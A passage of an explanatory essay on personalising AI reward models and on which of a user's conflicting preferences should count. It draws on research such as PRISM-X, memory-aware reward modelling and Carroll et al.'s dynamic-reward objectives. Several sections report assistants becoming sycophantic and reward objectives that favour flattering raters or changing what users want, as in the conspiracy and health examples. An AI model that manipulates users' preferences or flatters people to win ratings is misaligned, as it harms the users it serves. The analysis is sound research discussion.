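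The approach works only if the reward model responds to the context it receives. To train and test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the same two replies appear twice, each time with a context that makes a different reply better. In one example, someone asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay about vitamins is better if the request is for a nutrition class, and the one about restaurant sales is better if it is for a business competition. When given the context, a small reward model chose correctly 75% of the time, and 96% after training on similar examples. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers designed them to be easy to judge once the context was clear, so real situations should be harder.

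Some models ignored the context even when it was explicit. When the prompt said to rate poor replies higher, the small reward model still agreed with people's ordinary preferences in 65% of real chatbot comparisons. After training, this fell to 52%, but a model that followed the instruction would have been far below half. Together with the inconsistent reactions to user profiles described earlier, this suggests that developers should check whether a context changes the ranking of replies before relying on it. They could use paired situations like those in *PairPref* for that check.

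A context can also stay the same across many requests. GPT-4 Turbo wrote profiles of five simulated users, based on 32 choices by each user. The trained reward model predicted 76% of further choices with these profiles, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the user's true profile.

### A slow part and a fast part

A learned *z*, a stated context and a stored profile can each contain both lasting and momentary preferences. A developer who wants to keep them apart can write the reward as a sum:

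score(reply) = common part + slow part for this user + fast part for this situation

The common part is what nearly everyone wants, such as a correct answer. The slow part corresponds to the user part of an observed preference, and the fast part corresponds to its session and turn parts.

The slow and fast parts need different data. To estimate the slow part, a developer needs the same user's choices from many sessions, because a choice in a single session could reflect either the user's lasting preferences or the circumstances that evening. The fast part requires judgements of similar replies in different situations, with a record of each situation. Those judgements can come from different people if a situation affects them in similar ways. If tiredness makes one user want bare answers and another want encouragement, the developer needs several tired sessions and several rested ones from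 each user. An unrecorded circumstance, such as a long commute, will add noise if it is rare and distort the estimate of the slow part if it recurs.

Even with perfect data, the developer has to decide what counts as a normal situation. For the student in the earlier example, the explanation scores 0.85 points higher than the alternative in the afternoon and 0.85 points lower at night. Positive numbers in the table favour the explanation.

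| What the slow part represents | Slow part | Fast part, afternoon | Fast part, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon choices | +0.85 | 0 | −1.70 |
| Equal average of afternoon and night | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| Average of logs, with four nights per afternoon | −0.51 | +1.36 | −0.34 |
| Night choices | −0.85 | +1.70 | 0 |

All four rows predict the same picks, so we can't use the data to choose between them. The student mostly opens the assistant at night, so a developer who averages the logs gets the third row, where the student appears to have a lasting preference for bare answers.

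### Memories as an input

Including a user's whole history in the prompt would give a reward model plenty of evidence about their lasting goals, but long prompts can make its judgments less accurate. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as judges of replies to long prompts. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing once the material reached 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Newer models may do better, but many systems retrieve only a few relevant memories instead of including the whole history.

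*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people prefer replies written with memories about them. Its 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce profiles of themselves, which they could edit, and added recent events from their lives. For each of the participants' past queries, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one reply with the memories and one without. Participants then compared the two replies, and 821 judgements remained after quality checks.

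| Instruction given to the model | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memory therefore gave no consistent advantage, and pushing models to use it more made the replies less popular. The results varied widely between models. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's replies with memory by 48% to 37%, but Gemini's without memory by 60% to 31%. The researchers also selected the queries where memory changed the reply most, so the results may not represent everyday use.

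Their reward model compares the two replies on twelve features. Three concern memory, such as whether the reply assumes more about the user than the evidence supports, and the other nine are general, such as the reply's length. A regression learns how much weight to give each feature. The researchers tested the model on people whose judgements it had not been trained on, using the 291 pairs where the participant had called one reply "much better".

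| Method of predicting the user's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the reply without memory | 55.0% |
| Skywork, an existing reward model, with the memories | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, with a list of criteria | 59.6% |
| New reward model, memory features only | 62.5% |
| New reward model, general features only | 67.0% |
| New reward model, all features | 72.8% |

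The existing evaluators overvalued replies that used memory. Skywork chose the reply with memory in 81% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 67%, while participants chose it in 45%. An assistant trained on the evaluators' scores would learn to mention personal details more often than users want.

The new model's advantage is real but smaller than the comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests. The published accuracies imply that a simpler rule would be right about 64% of the time. That rule chooses the reply without memory when Gemini wrote the pair, and the reply with memory otherwise. The model gives the most weight to the number of headings and the length, which means that much of what it learned is a general preference about formatting. It also applies the same weights to every user. It uses memories to judge whether a reply suits the user, but it has no slowly changing component that could represent one person's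 unusual dislike of headings.

The researchers describe their model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 74% rate at which participants repeated their own strong preferences three days later (68% for all preferences). But a model could score higher than 74%. If each judgement had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, repeated judgements would agree 74% of the time, and a perfect model would predict 85% of them. If people's wishes had instead changed in those three days, a model would need information about the day as well as the person.

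### Personalised training with real people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personalised training with real people. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ratings of chatbot replies that 1,500 people had given in 2023 for an earlier study. The pooled version learned from everyone's ratings. The personalised version also learned a set of numbers for each person, which it takes as input before the prompt. Both used forms of direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

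Two years after the ratings, 530 of the participants returned and talked to both the original model and a model whose prompt described them. They didn't know which was which.

| Model | Share choosing its first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
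| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on people's ratings, with or without personalisation. Personalisation added about 1.5 points out of 100, and when participants ranked the models after full conversations, the two trained versions did not differ significantly. Nobody received a version with another person's numbers, so the study can't show how much of this small gain came from using the person's own. Any gain that did had lasted two years, which is some evidence that preferences have a slow-changing part. The poor result for descriptions in the prompt is weaker evidence about personalisation, because it was largely due to shorter replies and the models were small.

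The trained versions had also become more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for reply length. Training on people's immediate ratings had given the models habits that other studies, described earlier, link to worse outcomes for users.

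The study also casts doubt on tests that use simulated users. GPT-4o read each participant's profile and four conversations, then had to name the participant's favourite model. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. However, GPT-4o ranked the four models in nearly the right order overall. Simulations may therefore be adequate for choosing between training methods but a poor guide to what one person wants.

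### Learning one person's impulses

A reward model fitted to one user can learn that user's impulses more precisely than a pooled one. Suppose a second student asks for bare answers on 19 nights out of 20 and regrets it every morning. The pooled model at the start of this section scores short replies 0.66 points higher than long ones, and a model fitted to this student's choices scores them 2.9 points higher. If the assistant gives bare answers 20% of the time before training, then under the formula for ideal RLHF with a training strength of 1, training raises that to 33% with the pooled scores and 83% with the personal ones. Personal training moves the assistant further towards an impulse when the impulse is stronger. The same change would be an improvement for a student who made the same choices and stood by them.

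Pooling protects users only from impulses that other people don't share, so it does little against flattery, which many people reward. Kirk and colleagues measured the rise in sycophancy across both trained versions together, so their results don't show whether personalisation made it worse.

Separating slow and fast parts doesn't solve the problem either if both learn from the same reactions. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) represent each user with two vectors, or lists of numbers, that help decide which stored preferences enter the assistant's prompt. The long-term vector carries over between sessions. The short-term vector loses a tenth of its value each turn and returns to zero at the start of each session. The user's next message produces a weak reward. Words such as "thanks" count in favour of the preferences just used, and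 words such as "redo" count against them. The reward moves both vectors in the same direction, but it moves the short-term one five times as far.

The system combines the long-term and short-term vectors as 2 × long-term + 5 × short-term. Suppose the student thanks the assistant for ten bare answers in one evening, and each thank-you moves the long-term vector by 0.01 and the short-term vector by 0.05 towards a preference for short replies.

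| Time | Pull from the long-term vector | Pull from the short-term vector |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first evening | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| Start of the next session | 0.20 | 0 |
| Start of the session after nine such evenings | 1.80 | 0 |

After nine evenings, the student would begin an afternoon session with almost as strong a pull towards short replies as at the end of the first night (1.80 against 1.83). In practice, the system compares each reward with the user's recent average, which would slow this down, but nothing in the long-term vector distinguishes a repeated impulse from a lasting goal.

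The evidence that these vectors capture lasting preferences is also weak. Across 60 simulated users, the similarity between two users' long-term vectors correlated at only 0.04 with the overlap in their preferences. The system completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.3% for an assistant with no memory between sessions, though the system's users had to type less. Hao and colleagues gave the simulated users fixed preferences, so the tests couldn't show what happens when someone repeatedly rewards a reply they later regret.

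A penalty for departing from the average user, like the one Poddar and colleagues apply to *z*, would limit how strong a learned impulse could become, but it would equally weaken an unusual goal that the user cares about. As a more selective safeguard, the developer could update the slow part only from choices users make in advance, ratings they give after the consequences are clear, and their own statements. Reactions during a session would update only the fast part.

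Kirk and colleagues provide some support for relying on users' own statements. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it when given the chance. Participants also found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn from what they deliberately told it than from passive sources such as chat history (74 versus 52 out of 100).

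The fast part would still contain a detailed record of each user's impulses. A developer could use it to predict when the student is likely to ask for something they will regret, and offer a hint first. A company that wanted longer sessions could use the same predictions to choose the replies each user finds hardest to resist.

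## Which preference should count when they conflict

Suppose an assistant knows everything relevant about the student at turn nine. The student wants to understand statistics, is tired, wants just the answer now, and will wish in the morning that they had worked through the exercise. Better inference can't resolve this conflict between the student's own preferences, so the assistant has to decide which of them to act on.

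*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example of this conflict. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction, which she gave for this very situation, and help her order fast food.

### The claims of each self

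The simplest policy is to do what the user asks now. The user often knows something that the assistant doesn't. A student who asks for the answer to an exercise, for example, may have already finished it on paper. A mistake usually does little harm, since the student can ask for the explanation tomorrow. It is also unclear what gives the assistant the right to overrule the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about society's good, but a company that decided when millions of tired students may have an answer would be in a similar position.

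The argument for favoring the planning self is that it chooses when neither the effort nor the reward is immediate, so present bias affects it less. An assistant that always followed the latest request also couldn't help anyone keep a resolution. Many people want that help, including the participants who paid for their own proofreading deadlines. On this view, Alice exercised her autonomy when she asked the assistant to refuse, and an assistant that orders the burger disregards it.

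But planners can be wrong about the life they are planning. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If an assistant pushed him into becoming one, he would hate it. The afternoon student makes a similar but smaller error by planning three hours of exercises without allowing for fatigue.

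Unlike the other two selves, a later self has seen how things turned out. Hindsight feedback relies on this, and it worked well for shoppers who learned whether the television was really 8K. It works less well when the assistant has helped to form the later opinion. In a continuation of Alice's story, the assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it, and approving of everything the assistant did, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

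A cautious designer could act only on preferences that a user holds consistently over time. There are more of these than the example suggests, since the student cares both at midnight and in the morning that the number is correct. A developer could train a reward model only on comparisons that a user makes the same way in advance, at the time and afterwards, and nobody could object that it favoured the user's preferences from the wrong moment. But this would exclude comparisons between explanations and bare answers, so the reward model would learn nothing about the conflict that prompted the question.

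The remaining option is to let users decide which of their preferences should take priority. A student might say "hold me to explanations on weekdays, but if I tell you I've already done it on paper, just check my number". This rule settles turn nine without the assistant needing a theory of the student's true interests. It also covers the case where the student has already done the work, which a flat refusal would get wrong. However, the rule reflects what the student wanted when they set it, and they may later want to drop it.

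### Welfare economics without a true self

Economists have argued about the same choice for years. Beshears and colleagues look for normative preferences behind people's mistakes, and Laibson is willing to treat present bias as one of the mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences altogether. They describe each choice by the options available and by its *ancillary conditions*, such as the time of the decision or which option is the default. An economist then compares options by this rule:

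x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is also available, whatever the ancillary conditions

Suppose the student chooses the explanation over the bare answer in the afternoon, does the reverse at midnight, and never chooses a wrong answer when a correct reply is available. Under the criterion, both correct replies are then unambiguously better than the wrong answer, but neither is unambiguously better than the other.

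Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to narrow this gap by discarding some choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the student asked for bare answers in the belief that reading them was good preparation for the exam, the economist could discard the midnight choices. Tiredness alone isn't such evidence, because a tired student may still understand what each reply offers. Nor does a choice that changes with the hour show which version is the mistake.

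In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the whole search for mistakes in people's choices. In their view, behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what the inner agent would choose if the shell stopped interfering. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. A customer who reasoned perfectly could still pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, if cake is simply more appealing when it is closer. That customer would have made no error of logic or fact, so there would be no corrected preference to recover.

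Hausman (2016) replies in *On the Econ Within* that economists can correct for errors without believing in an inner rational agent. Someone who drinks bleach from a bottle labelled "water" has made a mistake, and we can say so without supposing that they have complete and consistent preferences about everything else. Bernheim (2021), in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, accepts that people may form their judgements only when they have to choose. He would discard a choice only if the person misunderstood what they were choosing, and would treat any remaining conflict as a real ambiguity in what is good for them.

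These replies justify correcting false beliefs. An assistant should, for example, correct a student who thinks that doubling a sample halves the margin of error before the student decides how many people to survey. But the replies don't show that the student's afternoon preferences are the real ones. A developer who trains on choices made in advance is therefore making a value judgement about which preferences count, as the earlier point that wants can't be read from behaviour alone suggested. That judgement may be a good one, but the developer should be able to defend it to users.

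Sugden draws a more radical conclusion in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He proposes that economists assess people's opportunities instead of how well their preferences are satisfied. On this view, people should be able to get what they want when they want it, even if they want something else later. An assistant built on this principle would give the student the answer at midnight and the explanation in the afternoon, without treating either request as a lapse. The proposal is attractive for a shop, whose stock has little effect on what customers want. It is harder to apply to an assistant that talks to the same person every night, because those conversations may change what the person wants.

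### When the assistant can change what the user wants

Carroll and colleagues model exactly this problem. Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In their *dynamic-reward* model, the reward function has a parameter, θ, that stands for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. What the assistant does can change it:

probability of the next situation and next θ, given the present situation, the present θ and the assistant's action

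The same action can then score well under one θ and badly under another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best under every θ the user could reach. The developer must choose which θ's scores to add up, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this.

The following example uses invented numbers and covers three evenings. Each evening the assistant can do nothing, give bare answers or give guided help. Bare answers are habit-forming, but an evening without them restores the user's wish to learn.

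| | Nothing | Bare answers | Guided help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a student who wants to learn | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Score from a student who wants only answers | 0 | +6 | −4 |
| What the student wants the next evening | To learn | Only answers | To learn |

The next table gives the best plan under each objective, depending on what the student wants on the first evening.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Starts out wanting to learn | Starts out wanting only answers |
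|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The student's on each evening | Answers | Answers |
| Final reward | The student's after the last evening | Answers | Answers |
| Initial reward | The student's on the first evening | Guided help | Answers |
| Natural shifts | The student's as they would have been without the assistant | Guided help | Answers once, then guided help |
| Constrained real-time | The student's on each evening, but the assistant may not alter what the student wants | Guided help | Nothing once, then guided help |
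| Myopic | The student's tonight, ignoring later evenings | Guided help | Answers |
| Privileged | A student who wants to learn, chosen by the developer | Guided help | Guided help |
| ParetoUD | Every possible student's, none of whom may do worse than with no assistant | Nothing | Nothing |

Real-time reward can favour changing what the student wants, even though it sounds the most respectful because it always uses the student's preference at the time. For the student who wants to learn, guided help scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Bare answers score −4 on the first evening, but by the second the student wants only answers, so the total is −4 + 6 + 6 = 8. The best plan is therefore to annoy the student once and then serve a student who is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them once he had become a conspiracy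 theorist. There too, converting him gives the higher total from the third step on. They class recommenders that maximise total clicks as using real-time reward.

Final reward is worse. By the last evening, the student wants only answers and scores each of the three evenings of answers at 6, for a total of 18. Even with only one evening, the assistant would give the answer, because receiving it would change the student's preferences so that they would score it at 6. According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore get a higher rating by changing the rater's mind with flattery or a confident tone.

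Planning over a shorter period helps only sometimes. With two evenings instead of three, guided help wins by 4 to 2 under real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that when a change in the user is permanent and raises the average score per step, a long enough plan will always include it. But they also give the example of clickbait, which appears to be the best choice when a recommender plans only one step ahead. A recommender that plans further ahead can account for the user trust it would lose by showing clickbait.

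Initial reward, which judges a system by the preferences a person started with, removes the incentive to make a student easier to please, but it also locks in those starting preferences. A student who at first wants only answers will keep getting only answers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client, Charlie, who initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie had been about to question them.

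Under natural shifts, the tired student gets an answer tonight and guidance from tomorrow, which most people would probably consider the right help. This works because students in the example recover their interest overnight. A student who would never recover it alone would get answers indefinitely, since the objective allows nothing better than what would have happened anyway. The developer also has to know what a user would have wanted without the assistant, which nobody can observe for daily users.

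The last objectives avoid bad influence by giving up useful help. The constrained version withholds tonight's answer because giving it would change what the student wants tomorrow. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows only inaction. ParetoUD, which looks for a plan that is *unambiguously desirable*, also allows only inaction here, even when the student asks to learn. Two evenings of guided help and one of answers would be barely acceptable to the student who wants to learn (4 − 4 = 0), but not to the one who wants only answers (6 − 8 = −2). Like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, ParetoUD gives no useful guidance when the selves disagree strongly.

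Only the privileged objective gives guided help in both cases, and it does so because the developer has decided that the student should want to learn. The numbers can't justify that decision, because the same numbers could describe an office worker who starts out writing every routine email by hand and comes to prefer having the assistant write them. In that case, many people would consider it progress to turn the first kind of user into the second.

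Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it. The eight objectives are also simplifications, and a developer could combine them. For instance, the developer could use real-time reward and limit how far the assistant may shift what users want, though setting that limit requires deciding which shifts are bad.

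### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that nobody can decide which preference should count without asking what users want to want. Earlier proposals try to stop a recommender from shifting preferences, or penalise shifts that would not have happened without it, but some people welcome such shifts. A student who hopes to start enjoying statistics would be glad if guided help had that effect, while another who only needs to pass might resent it. The assistant causes the same change in both students, so studying cause and effect can't separate help from manipulation.

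A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin cross the two:

| | Likes it | Dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Is glad to feel that way** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Wishes they didn't** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

The man who reads the news in bed has a guilty pleasure, and a student who dislikes exercises but wishes they didn't has a guilty hatred. Ashton and Franklin also distinguish wishes about one's *future* preferences, such as when one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to come to like them. A guilty pleasure doesn't always come with such a wish. Someone can be embarrassed by bad films and not intend to give them up, so an assistant that noticed the embarrassment and started recommending documentaries would be presuming too much.

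People also care about how their preferences change. A student might be happy to lose interest in bare answers because they discovered they can do the exercises, but not because the assistant had been making its bare answers slightly worse. Ashton and Franklin call such concerns *preference-change preferences* and suggest asking for consent before making a recommendation likely to change someone. They compare this to film classifications, which warn people about a film's contents before they watch it. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and treat the inference as an anomaly if they reject it.

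This would make manipulation harder but not impossible. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences, and then change the preferences with the user's full approval. An assistant that spent a month telling a student that nobody needs statistics any more could get the student's sincere consent to answers without explanations. There can also be preferences about meta-preferences, and so on, with no obvious place to stop.

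Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences change more slowly than single requests, though they accept that an event such as a chronic illness can change a person's meta-preferences. If they are right, meta-preferences would still be the better guide. Their paper is a short argument without an experiment, but PRISM-X offers some support, since most of its participants stood by statements they had made two years earlier.

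For training, this means recording a user's rule about their choices along with the choices themselves. In the earlier example, the student's choices put the explanation 0.85 points ahead in the afternoon and 0.85 behind at night. If the student says the afternoon should count for 70%, the explanation leads by 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.34 points. Few people will express the rule as a percentage, so a language model would have to interpret something like "mostly keep me honest". When the assistant asks for the rule, it should describe the conflict plainly and let the student name exceptions.

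### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to balance a user's *immediate desires* (what they are asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally), *final goals* (the deeper reasons for the request), unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. It lists these without ranking them.

Anthropic's guidance on reliance comes closest to the student's case. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, as the student did at the start of the session. So Claude shouldn't give the student answers without explanation all term, as if they had never mentioned the exam.

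Other parts of the constitution support granting the request. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and shouldn't assume too much about what someone "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. By analogy, Claude could give the student the answer, 2.4, and mention that the method is likely to come up in the exam. Refusing, or pretending not to know the answer, would conflict with Anthropic's aim that Claude care for users without being paternalistic or dishonest.

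OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is, which leaves room for other evidence. A new section explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

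Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the change to OpenAI's Model Spec as asking the model to grasp what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can raise such points where appropriate, for example that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But it may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

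This means the model should not act on the regret it predicts the student will feel in the morning as though the student had already expressed it, even if the prediction is accurate. At turn nine, a model following the Spec could remind the student in one sentence that they had wanted to understand this for the exam, then give the answer if they still want it. Repeating the reminder every night would soon become nagging. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should use a person's history without letting it override the details of a request, which again favours giving the answer.

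The two companies' guidance therefore leads to much the same reply, probably the number with two lines of working and an offer to go through the method tomorrow. Anthropic has Claude judge a pattern of use by whether the person would endorse relying on Claude this way, while OpenAI puts more weight on a procedure in which the model points out what the user may have overlooked and leaves the decision to them. By the twentieth night of giving only the answer, Claude has a clearer reason under Anthropic's standard to bring up the user's reliance on it.

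Both leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. They conflict in Alice's case, and also when a student begins the session with "don't give me the answer, even if I beg" and later begs for it. Respect for autonomy could mean keeping to the first instruction or following the second. OpenAI's ban on treating predictions as decisions doesn't help, because this student did make a decision.

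An assistant could reasonably hold to such a rule for a while if the student made it recently, had this situation in mind and would lose little by waiting. It could remind the student of the rule, offer a hint, and give the answer if the student tries the hint and asks again. Alice's request for refusals is harder because it has no end date and covers what an adult eats. If the assistant has reminded her of the request and she still wants her order, she should probably get it.

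Users who want a firmer commitment can choose a product that provides one. Anthropic lets companies that build on Claude restrict its default behavior, and OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its limits. A tutoring company can tell the model not to give a bare answer until the student has tried the exercise. A student who signs up for that tutor has chosen the rule in advance, but can still use a general assistant instead.
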